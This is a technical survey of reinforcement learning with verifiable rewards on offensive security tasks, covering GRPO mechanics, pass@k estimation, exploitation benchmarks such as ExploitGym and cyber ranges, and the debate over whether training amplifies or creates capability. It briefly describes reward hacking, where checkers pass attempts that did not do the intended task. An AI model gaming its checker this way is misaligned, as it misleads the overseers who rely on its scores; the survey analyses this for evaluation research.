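# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on hard security tasks: how much it adds to capable models, and where the gain stops

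## How reinforcement learning with automatic checkers works and how success is counted

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose outcome a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. The best-known uses are in mathematics and programming, where answers and test results are easy to verify. Computer security also suits the method because a program can easily check whether a secret string matches or whether a given input crashes a piece of software.

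How much this training adds to a model that is already good at hard security tasks is disputed. It may mostly make existing abilities more reliable, it may teach new ones, or it may add little compared with the general training that comes before it. The answer determines whether a large collection of security exercises is worth building. It also matters to defenders. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of attacks on real software, note that a model able to turn a bug into a working attack can help defenders judge how severe the bug is, decide what to patch first and test their mitigations, but also lowers the expertise an attacker needs. The answer matters, too, to people who judge the risk of releasing a model. They test the model as it stands, but the developer can train it further, and so can anyone else once the weights are public. If a modest amount of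 extra training makes the model much more capable, a test before release understates the risk.

### One training step

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train open models after pretraining. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually took its reward from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. It used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs another network to estimate the expected reward of an attempt.

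*DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed that network. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. The paper's rewards still came from a learned model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later combined GRPO with rule-based checks on a large scale.

A GRPO step begins with one task and a group of rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt, with all its reasoning and tool calls. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question; *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16, for 32 questions at a time. The checker, the program that decides whether a rollout succeeded, gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every rollout:

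advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one.

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one less would give +1.62 and −0.54 but wouldn't change the direction of the update.

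Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if a share p of the rollouts succeeds, each success has advantage √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)). With one success in eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38; with seven in eight, each success gets +0.38 and the failure −2.65. The update therefore mainly reinforces the rare success on a hard task and mainly punishes the rare failure on a nearly solved one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, since dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. Mroueh also proves that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, repeated updates settle at a success rate above the model's starting rate, provided the starting rate was not zero.

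Two mechanisms keep a single batch from changing the model too much. The update multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a range around 1. A penalty also grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself. The reference can be updated during training. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced it with the latest model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, which let the model move far from its starting point.

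Later algorithms mostly change one part of this step. According to *SetPO* (2026), DAPO clips asymmetrically and keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure, since other groups give no training signal, and GSPO computes the probability ratio over the whole response. CISPO limits the weight of extreme tokens but keeps them in the update, according to *DISPO* (2026).

Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers is harder to apply to security tasks because their rollouts are long. In *ExploitGym*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made about 257 model calls over some 50 minutes in an average successful attempt. In training, a single 0 or 1 would have to grade all of those calls, so wrong turns in a successful attempt would earn the same credit as the step that mattered. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems with training over many turns: processors that have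 finished short rollouts sit idle until the long ones end, and the model explores less as training goes on, even though multi-turn tasks have the largest number of possible situations to explore. Its system generates rollouts and updates the model at the same time. GPT-5.5 spent about 70 minutes on the average *ExploitGym* task, solved or not. At that pace, one update on 512 rollouts, the batch size *DeepSeek-R1* used, would take roughly 600 hours of agent time, though most of it could run in parallel.

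### What the checker verifies

Most security checkers either compare an answer with a stored one or execute something and watch the result.

The oldest checker design uses a secret flag. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the organisers hide a string inside a deliberately flawed program or server, and whoever submits the string has solved it, however they obtained it. *ExploitGym* generates a new flag for each environment and protects it so that only code running with privileges the agent should not have can read it, which makes a correct flag evidence of unauthorised code execution. Wang and colleagues also use an AI judge, which reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent used the intended bug, so their published scores depend on both the flag check and the judge.

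In vulnerability reproduction, the agent must construct an input that triggers a known bug, and the checker uses crash reports to judge success. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in CyberGym, the main benchmark of this kind. The checker runs the submitted input on a vulnerable build and a patched build of the software, and the input passes only if it crashes the vulnerable build but not the patched one. Requiring that the patched build not crash excludes most crashes unrelated to the known bug.

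For repair tasks, the usual checker is a test suite. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from software repositories, established this approach. The agent edits the code, and the project's own tests are run to check the result. For vulnerability detection, the agent reads some code and states whether it is vulnerable, and the checker compares its answer with a known label in the dataset. This checker needs the least compute because it doesn't run any code, but on a balanced yes-or-no dataset, random guessing earns the reward half the time.

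All of these checkers can pass an attempt that didn't do the intended task, though developers generally trust them more than learned judges. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

Some newer evaluations don't score attempts only as pass or fail. FrontierCyber, which the security lab Irregular built around real phones, databases and live networks, counts a hidden flag or a forced change in the target system as a full success, but it also includes markers that show partial progress. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), automatic checks, human experts and a scoring agent share the grading. This gives more information per attempt but brings back the judgement that RLVR was designed to avoid, so such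 a benchmark is easier to use for measuring a model than for training one.

### From capture-the-flag to cyber ranges

CTF challenges are usually ranked the easiest of these tasks. Their programs are small, and somebody planted the flaw, so a solution certainly exists. Two common collections, Cybench and NYU CTF, contain 40 and 200 challenges respectively. Vulnerability reproduction comes next and uses real projects with large codebases. CyberGym has 1,507 of these tasks, and its standard setting gives the agent the source code and a description of the bug. In exploitation tasks, which are ranked harder still, the agent starts with an input that triggers the bug and must turn it into a security breach. *ExploitGym* has 898 such tasks: 520 on ordinary applications, 185 on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and 193 on the Linux kernel. Cyber ranges are ranked hardest. They are simulated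 networks in which the agent must chain many steps, each depending on the last.

Scores follow this order only roughly. On CyberGym, OpenAI reported 85.6% for its GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *GPT-5.5-Cyber schlägt Mythos 5 im Cyber-Benchmark*. The best result on *ExploitGym* in May 2026 was far lower. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, about 17%, and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Those attempts had a two-hour limit and ran with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that Mythos Preview had solved, 45 of the 157 exploits still worked.

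The results on cyber ranges don't fit this pattern. One range, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The 60% success rate on the first range is well above the 17% on exploits, even though ranges are supposedly harder. The most likely explanation is that a range tests persistence over many steps, each of which can be easier than attacking a browser engine. Two ranges are also too few to compare reliably with 898 exploits.

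Difficulty also varies widely within a single benchmark. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran twelve configurations of small open models, each of which fit on a single graphics card, on ten CyberGym tasks. The models succeeded in 85.2% of runs on the six easier tasks, and even the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, solved most of those tasks. On the other four, they succeeded in 18.8% of runs, and on the two hardest, in only 3 of 72. A benchmark average can therefore rise because a model has become more reliable on the easier tasks, even if it hasn't improved on the harder ones.

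Several of these tests are now close to their ceiling. CyberGym leaves the strongest models little room to improve, and Wang and colleagues say that frontier models perform strongly on many of the earlier benchmarks for CTF, reproduction and patching. AISI's set of timed cyber tasks is also saturated, and the institute is building harder evaluations with active defences. In May, models still had plenty of room to improve on *ExploitGym* and ExploitBench. ExploitBench grades attacks on Chrome's engine in five tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports that Mythos, with occasional human hints, reached the top tier on 21 of 41 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 2. A model that already solves 85% of a benchmark can gain at most 15 points on it, however effective the training is, so a small gain near the ceiling is weak evidence that the training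 did little.

### One attempt or many

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100 is about 87%, because a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%.

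Since nobody observes p directly, evaluators estimate pass@k from a larger sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a standard way to do this. Run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. With 10 attempts, 1 success and k = 5 it is 126/252, and the estimate is 0.5. Inserting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.41, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. For a benchmark, the final figure is the average over its tasks.

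Estimates at large k can depend on very few successes. With 200 attempts and k = 100, two successes on a task give an estimate of 75%, three give 88% and four give 94%. A ten-point gap on such a task may therefore come from a single lucky attempt.

A model's score depends a good deal on the choice of k. Codex, the early programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Changing k can also reverse the ranking of two systems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. One system solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first leads at pass@1, by 53% to 13%. By 20 attempts the second leads, by about 84% to 67%, because the first has almost certainly solved the two easier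 problems but still has little chance on the hardest.

Pass@k also depends on how the evaluator samples. Chen and colleagues found for one small model that the best temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing models at a single temperature can therefore favour one of them at one end of the pass@k curve. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the attempts must be separate draws and that n must be reasonably large relative to k. Submissions within one rollout are not separate draws. In one run that García-Carrasco and colleagues describe, the model submitted 243 different inputs for the same task, all with the same formatting error, and together they count as one failed attempt for pass@k.

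In security, pass@1 matters to someone who runs an agent once and relies on the result. Someone with the time and money to run it many times cares about pass@k, because a captured flag or a working exploit shows by itself which attempt succeeded. News reports often mix up the two. The headline that Mythos Preview had cleared all of AISI's simulations was correct for pass@10, but its pass@1 on the industrial range was about 30%.

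The distinction also separates two effects RLVR might have. Amplification raises the frequency of solutions the model already finds sometimes, for example from 2% of attempts to 80%. A new capability is success on a task that the model did not solve before training, even in a very large number of attempts. Both raise pass@1, so pass@1 alone does not show which one occurred.

### Two comparisons that look alike

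A gain from RLVR always means a gain over some earlier model, and published results differ in which one they use.

One comparison sets the trained model against a base model, which has only been through pretraining. A well-known example is R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*. It was trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That gain includes everything reinforcement learning changed in the base model. Some of it may be elementary, such as laying out an answer properly, since the model was rewarded for correct format as well as for correct answers.

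The other comparison is between the trained model and its starting model, meaning the model just before the RLVR stage under discussion. This is the relevant comparison for a developer considering a stage of security training, and the starting model may already have had a great deal of RLVR on mathematics and code. The full *DeepSeek-R1* pipeline, for example, used a few thousand example dialogues, a round of reinforcement learning, a round of SFT, and then another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. The gain from that last round alone is a much narrower quantity than the full difference between the finished model and the base.

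*DeepSeekMath* lies in between, because its starting model had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The models, tests and amount of training all differed from those of R1-Zero, so the gap between these gains of about 5 points and R1-Zero's 62 cannot show that a better starting model leaves less to gain. Testing this would require an experiment that gives different starting models the same training.

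For security tasks, an already-capable model is a starting model that has had broad training in reasoning and tool use and solves a fair share of the tasks in question. A model can therefore qualify on some tasks but not others. GPT-5.5-Cyber clearly qualifies on vulnerability reproduction. It is much less clear that any model of that generation qualified on kernel exploits, where GPT-5.5 solved 22 of 193 in May 2026.

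## The view that the training only makes existing abilities more reliable

If RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, the starting model limits what security training can achieve. Training on kernel exploits would make a model more consistent at the exploits it can already complete occasionally, but would not enable it to complete others. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They conclude that current RLVR "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns" and that a trained model's capacity "remains bounded by that of its base model". On their account, when a trained model solves a hard problem at the first attempt, its solution is usually one the base model would also have produced, given enough attempts.

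### What happens at a large number of attempts

To test this, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on pass@k, with k far higher than usual. For mathematics, they used released models that other groups had trained directly from base models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, and a mathematical version of Qwen2.5. They tested these on six benchmarks, from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For programming, they used CodeR1-Zero, trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, and DeepCoder-14B, the strongest open model of its kind. The main test was LiveCodeBench, with 279 recent problems. Neither programming model started from a base model. DeepCoder's starting model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and is therefore closer than the mathematics models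 to the capable models that matter in security.

The trained models had higher pass@k scores with one attempt, but the untrained models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. The programming benchmarks and a smaller experiment on visual reasoning showed the same pattern. *DeepSeekMath* had reported something similar earlier, but only for one model on two mathematics benchmarks.

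The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model missed four that the base model had solved and solved one that it had not.

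Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, on 2,000 competition problems. On held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% in the first 150 steps and to 28.3% by step 450. Over the same intervals, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%, so most of the loss in coverage came after most of the gain in reliability.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above its base model across the whole curve. A model of that size can therefore learn solutions it almost never produces by itself if another source supplies them.

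The claim that RLVR adds no coverage has better support than the claim that it removes some. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the MATH500 benchmark, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at k = 256, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. On the held-out competition problems, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. These differences are tiny, and MATH500 scores are almost at the maximum at that k, but they don't fit a general rule that the base model always scores higher at large k. The argument that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model also has limited support, because the direct measurement covered only two problems.

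### Why training rarely finds what the model cannot already do

Yue and colleagues propose several causes. A language model has so many possible outputs that unguided search would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes sensible attempts more likely, but it also limits the search to familiar kinds of attempt. Attempts that differ greatly from these usually fail, and the training update then makes them even less likely. The models in these experiments also wrote a single answer and were graded on it, with no chance to act in an environment, see the result and revise. The researchers suggest that interaction over many turns could provide experience that pretraining lacks.

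They also tested simpler explanations. Trained models give less varied output, but raising the sampling temperature to restore the variety did not close the gap at large k. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

A more basic obstacle is that, under the GRPO formula, the model learns nothing from a task in a step where every rollout in the group fails. All the rewards are 0, so their mean is 0, and each reward minus the mean is also 0. Every advantage is therefore 0. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the division still works.) If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^16.

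| Success rate of one rollout | Chance that all 16 fail | Chance that all 64 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, one success takes 1,000 rollouts on average, or nearly 1,200 hours of agent time at GPT-5.5's pace on *ExploitGym*. Even at the higher rate of 3 successes in 72 runs, which the small open models achieved on the two hardest CyberGym tasks, about half of the groups of 16 rollouts would contain no success and so provide no training signal.

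Models with the same benchmark average can differ in how many tasks are in this position. A model that scores 10% might solve every task one time in ten. About four in five groups of 16 attempts would then contain both successes and failures, and GRPO could learn from those groups. Another model with the same score might solve a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never. Each group would then be all successes or all failures, so every advantage would be zero and GRPO would learn nothing.

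Mroueh describes amplification mathematically for an idealised version of GRPO. The reward is 0 or 1, there is no clipping, and a penalty of strength β keeps the model near the starting model, which serves as a fixed reference. Each round is assumed to find the optimal distribution over outputs, with no limit on what the network can represent, and to use the exact success probability, which real training estimates from a group of outputs. Under these assumptions, each round multiplies the reference probability of every correct output by one factor and that of every incorrect output by a smaller factor. Correct solutions therefore keep their frequencies relative to each other, and an output with zero probability stays at zero.

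The success rate follows from this. Writing the odds for p/(1 − p), Mroueh's recursion comes to

new odds = starting odds × exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε)))

where p is the success rate after the previous round and ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. The exponential is always greater than 1, which is why the success rate after any round, and at any fixed point (a rate that the formula maps to itself), is above the starting rate.

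The strength of the penalty, β, makes a large difference. With β = 5, a task that starts at 1% rises to 7.0%, falls to 2.2% and settles near 3%. With β = 1, it reaches 99.6% in one round. Mroueh proves convergence only when the starting rate is close enough to a fixed point and the penalty is strong enough. One of the published simulations, with β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.1%, never settles.

A small experiment broadly agrees with the theory. A model with half a billion parameters improved from 21% to 37.5% on GSM8K after one pass through the training problems. Among the test questions Mroueh tracked, success rates that started at zero hardly changed.

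Taken literally, the formula implies that with a weak penalty, training should raise almost any success rate above zero to nearly 100%, even on hard tasks. In practice, training has to estimate the success rate from a limited number of rollouts. A group of 16 rollouts on a task with a 0.1% success rate nearly always contains no successes, just like a group on an impossible task. The practical threshold is the rate at which groups begin to contain successes, and it depends on how many rollouts the developer can run. Progress on other tasks may lift a task over that threshold, which is why defenders of RLVR recommend starting with easier tasks and training for longer.

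### Whether success at a large k counts as ability

The crossing curves are evidence about ability only if a success at the thousandth attempt shows ability, and in mathematics it may not. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and a base model guesses better than random.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its chain of thought, the written reasoning, are correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues used it to compare the base model Qwen2.5-32B with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, as Yue and colleagues had done with ordinary pass@k. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so a model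 with 8 billion parameters judged each one several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model solves most problems properly within a few attempts, and did not appear on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed its absence on Minerva to the benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, which the training had not covered.

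Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case. Six problems are too few to settle the question, and an 8-billion-parameter judge makes mistakes that careful human readers would not. Still, the stricter count gives good reason to doubt the claim that training narrows what a model can do on hard mathematics.

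The result from Wen and colleagues is weaker evidence that training creates anything new. They support the result with a theorem. Let a be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, b the chance that unsound reasoning does, and c the share of attempts that use sound reasoning. If a is greater than b, sound reasoning has an average advantage of (1 − c)(a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, so training raises c. But if c is zero, there are no sound attempts to reinforce. The theorem therefore describes training that amplifies sound reasoning the model already produces, which is better than amplifying right answers.

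### Flags, tests and yes-or-no labels

The guessing objection hardly applies to most security tasks. No realistic number of blind guesses will find a flag, and an agent that gets one by an unintended route owes little to luck. The same is true, a little less strictly, of an input that passes the crash check in vulnerability reproduction. In the theorem, b is therefore close to zero for these tasks. If an untrained model eventually caught up with a trained one on them, its successes would not be lucky guesses.

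The published evidence closest to security tasks comes from programming. Yue and colleagues point out that passing every unit test by guesswork is nearly impossible, yet the trained and starting models' curves still crossed on code. The stricter count therefore does not weaken this part of their case. However, Wen and colleagues cite a counterexample from another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron. Its developers reported that it stayed ahead of its starting model on a later version of LiveCodeBench, in tests with k up to 1,024. Guessing explains neither result, so the difference probably lies in the models and the training.

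Vulnerability detection with a yes-or-no label is at the other extreme. A coin toss has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%, so pass@k at large k measures nothing. The label is also a poor training signal. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts analyse the code correctly and always give the right label, and the other 90% guess. The checker rewards 55% of attempts, and about four in five of those are guesses. By the formula above, sound analysis has an average advantage of about 0.9. If guesses could not pass the checker, it would be 3.0. Wen and colleagues' objection therefore matters a good deal for this kind of security training, because a model's score can rise without any better understanding of the code.

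### Agents that act over many turns

Two papers from 2026 test training that includes interaction with an environment, which Yue and colleagues had identified as missing. Both report that the trained model stays ahead of the base model at large k. Neither used security tasks.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures pass@k with a second limit, T, on how many times the agent may use its tool in one attempt. The agent was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a search tool. The questions of most interest need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is. After GRPO on 200 questions, the model's success rate on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. With 64 attempts per question, it solved 81 of 100 test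 questions, compared with 77 for the starting model. The pass@k curves therefore crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues.

The numbers behind this are small. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. As a control, Zhai and colleagues tested both models on mathematics without the tool. Training gained three problems and lost three, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to establish a new capability, since a model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the gain as a reweighting of strategies that the starting model already had.

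Their comparison with SFT is firmer. A copy of the model trained to imitate 200 expert solutions to the same questions solved only 73. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the SFT copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. Imitation also cut the variety of search sequences to about a third. This qualifies the earlier finding that distilling DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning broadened a model, since here a small set of uniform demonstrations narrowed one.

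*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on programming with test feedback, tool use, database queries and a navigation game, and added a benchmark of terminal tasks. The trained models scored higher than the untrained ones at every k tested, up to 128, and two other training algorithms gave the same result. In the programming task, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and tries again, up to ten times. With eight full-length attempts at this task, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 48.3% to 59.0%.

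The individual steps did not improve. When both models faced the same situation in the programming task, the trained model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. But after the experimenters inserted a mistake, it chose the better step 67.3% of the time and finished the task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. The starting model also assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model better at combining steps it could already take into a long sequence that works.

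Making existing abilities more reliable can look like adding a new one. Suppose an agent gets past each stage of a 32-step task, retries included, 80% of the time. It completes the whole task in 0.08% of attempts and has about a 10% chance of finishing at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the 80% to 95%, it completes the task in 19% of attempts and will almost certainly finish at least once in 128. An evaluator who stopped at 128 attempts would probably report that only the trained model can do the task, although every stage was within the starting model's reach. By the strict definition, this is amplification. When each attempt takes an hour or more, the distinction makes little practical difference, because the starting model would need about 1,260 attempts on average to succeed once, and nobody is going to run that many.

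The gain also depends on how many turns the agent is allowed. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the usual turns, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% on the programming task, below its starting model's 34.0%. Varying the limit during training removed this deficit and raised the score to 38.1%. A security benchmark with a tight turn limit could therefore show no benefit, or even harm, from training that helps substantially when the agent has time to recover from its mistakes.

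## The view that enough training on the right tasks teaches new abilities

Proponents of the opposite view accept that the pass@k curves cross but dispute the cause. They attribute the ceiling to short training runs on badly chosen tasks, and argue that RLVR would raise it if developers trained for longer on tasks just beyond what the model can do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suggest that a model has little incentive to learn anything new when it can already solve its training tasks within a reasonable number of attempts. If they are right, Yue and colleagues' finding holds for the mathematics and programming tasks they used, but is weak evidence about tasks that a model almost never solves, such as the harder kernel exploits.

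### Getting a signal from tasks the model never solves

When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO gets no learning signal, so longer training on such tasks does not help by itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address this by first showing the model a few worked solutions.

The method first samples 256 answers to each training problem, with three different random seeds, and records how many attempts the model needs to get its first correct answer. Problems that take 33 to 256 attempts are labelled Frontier, and those with no correct answer in 256 are labelled Beyond. In each round, a teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems selected from both groups. Each solution includes a check at about the halfway point and a brief look at another method. The model learns to imitate these solutions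 through SFT, then trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that is hard but includes enough that the model sometimes solves. The cycle runs three times, with fresh sampling at the start of each round so that the range of problems can change as the model improves.

The worked solutions need to raise the success rate only slightly. At a rate of 2%, about 28% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success, and training can then continue with GRPO.

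Cai and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared it with GRPO alone. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO alone | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
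| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, GRPO alone lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. The contrast is clearest for Llama. On MATH500, GRPO alone raised its pass@1 from 9.2% to 12.4% but cut its pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%, the crossing pattern that Yue and colleagues described. The curriculum raised pass@256 to 88.0%. Qwen3-8B is an exception, since GRPO alone produced most of its gain and beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. The gains at pass@1 are harder to judge because the reported figures conflict. For the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, pass@1 is 63.9% in the main results but 46.1% on the full curve, where 63.9% is the figure for two attempts.

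The counts of individual problems support the same conclusion. Before training, the five models left 538 problems unsolved in 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these, but 350 were unsolved in total, so they must have failed 38 that they had solved before. If training had made no difference, chance in sampling would have produced about as many gains as losses.

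It is less clear whether the models were unable to solve the 226 problems before training. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model can fail 256 times in a row and still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so more attempts would probably have solved some of them. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 at the first attempt, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Many of its attempts may have reached the length limit or put the answer in the wrong format, in which case part of the gain came from learning to finish within the limit and format the answer correctly.

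The larger problem is that Cai and colleagues report no run that used the teacher's solutions without GRPO. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can broaden the range of problems a weaker one solves, so the solutions might account for much of the gain. The experiment is good evidence that a model can move past its starting range when training combines RLVR with outside help, but it does not show that RLVR can do this alone.

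### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, argues for prolonged training without new worked solutions. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL argues that long runs can teach a model to solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, describes a long run in detail. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply when they let the first run continue, so they split the training into eight runs. When progress stalled or scores fell,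 they replaced the reference copy, which limits how far the model can move, with the current model and cleared the optimiser's memory. They also sampled at a high temperature to keep the rollouts varied, and for part of the training they doubled the rollouts per task from 16 to 32.

Programming tasks earned partial credit equal to the share of tests passed, so GRPO can learn from them even when no attempt fully succeeds. If four programs pass 20%, 20%, 20% and 60% of the tests, the best one has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A single complete success among four attempts would produce the same values, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

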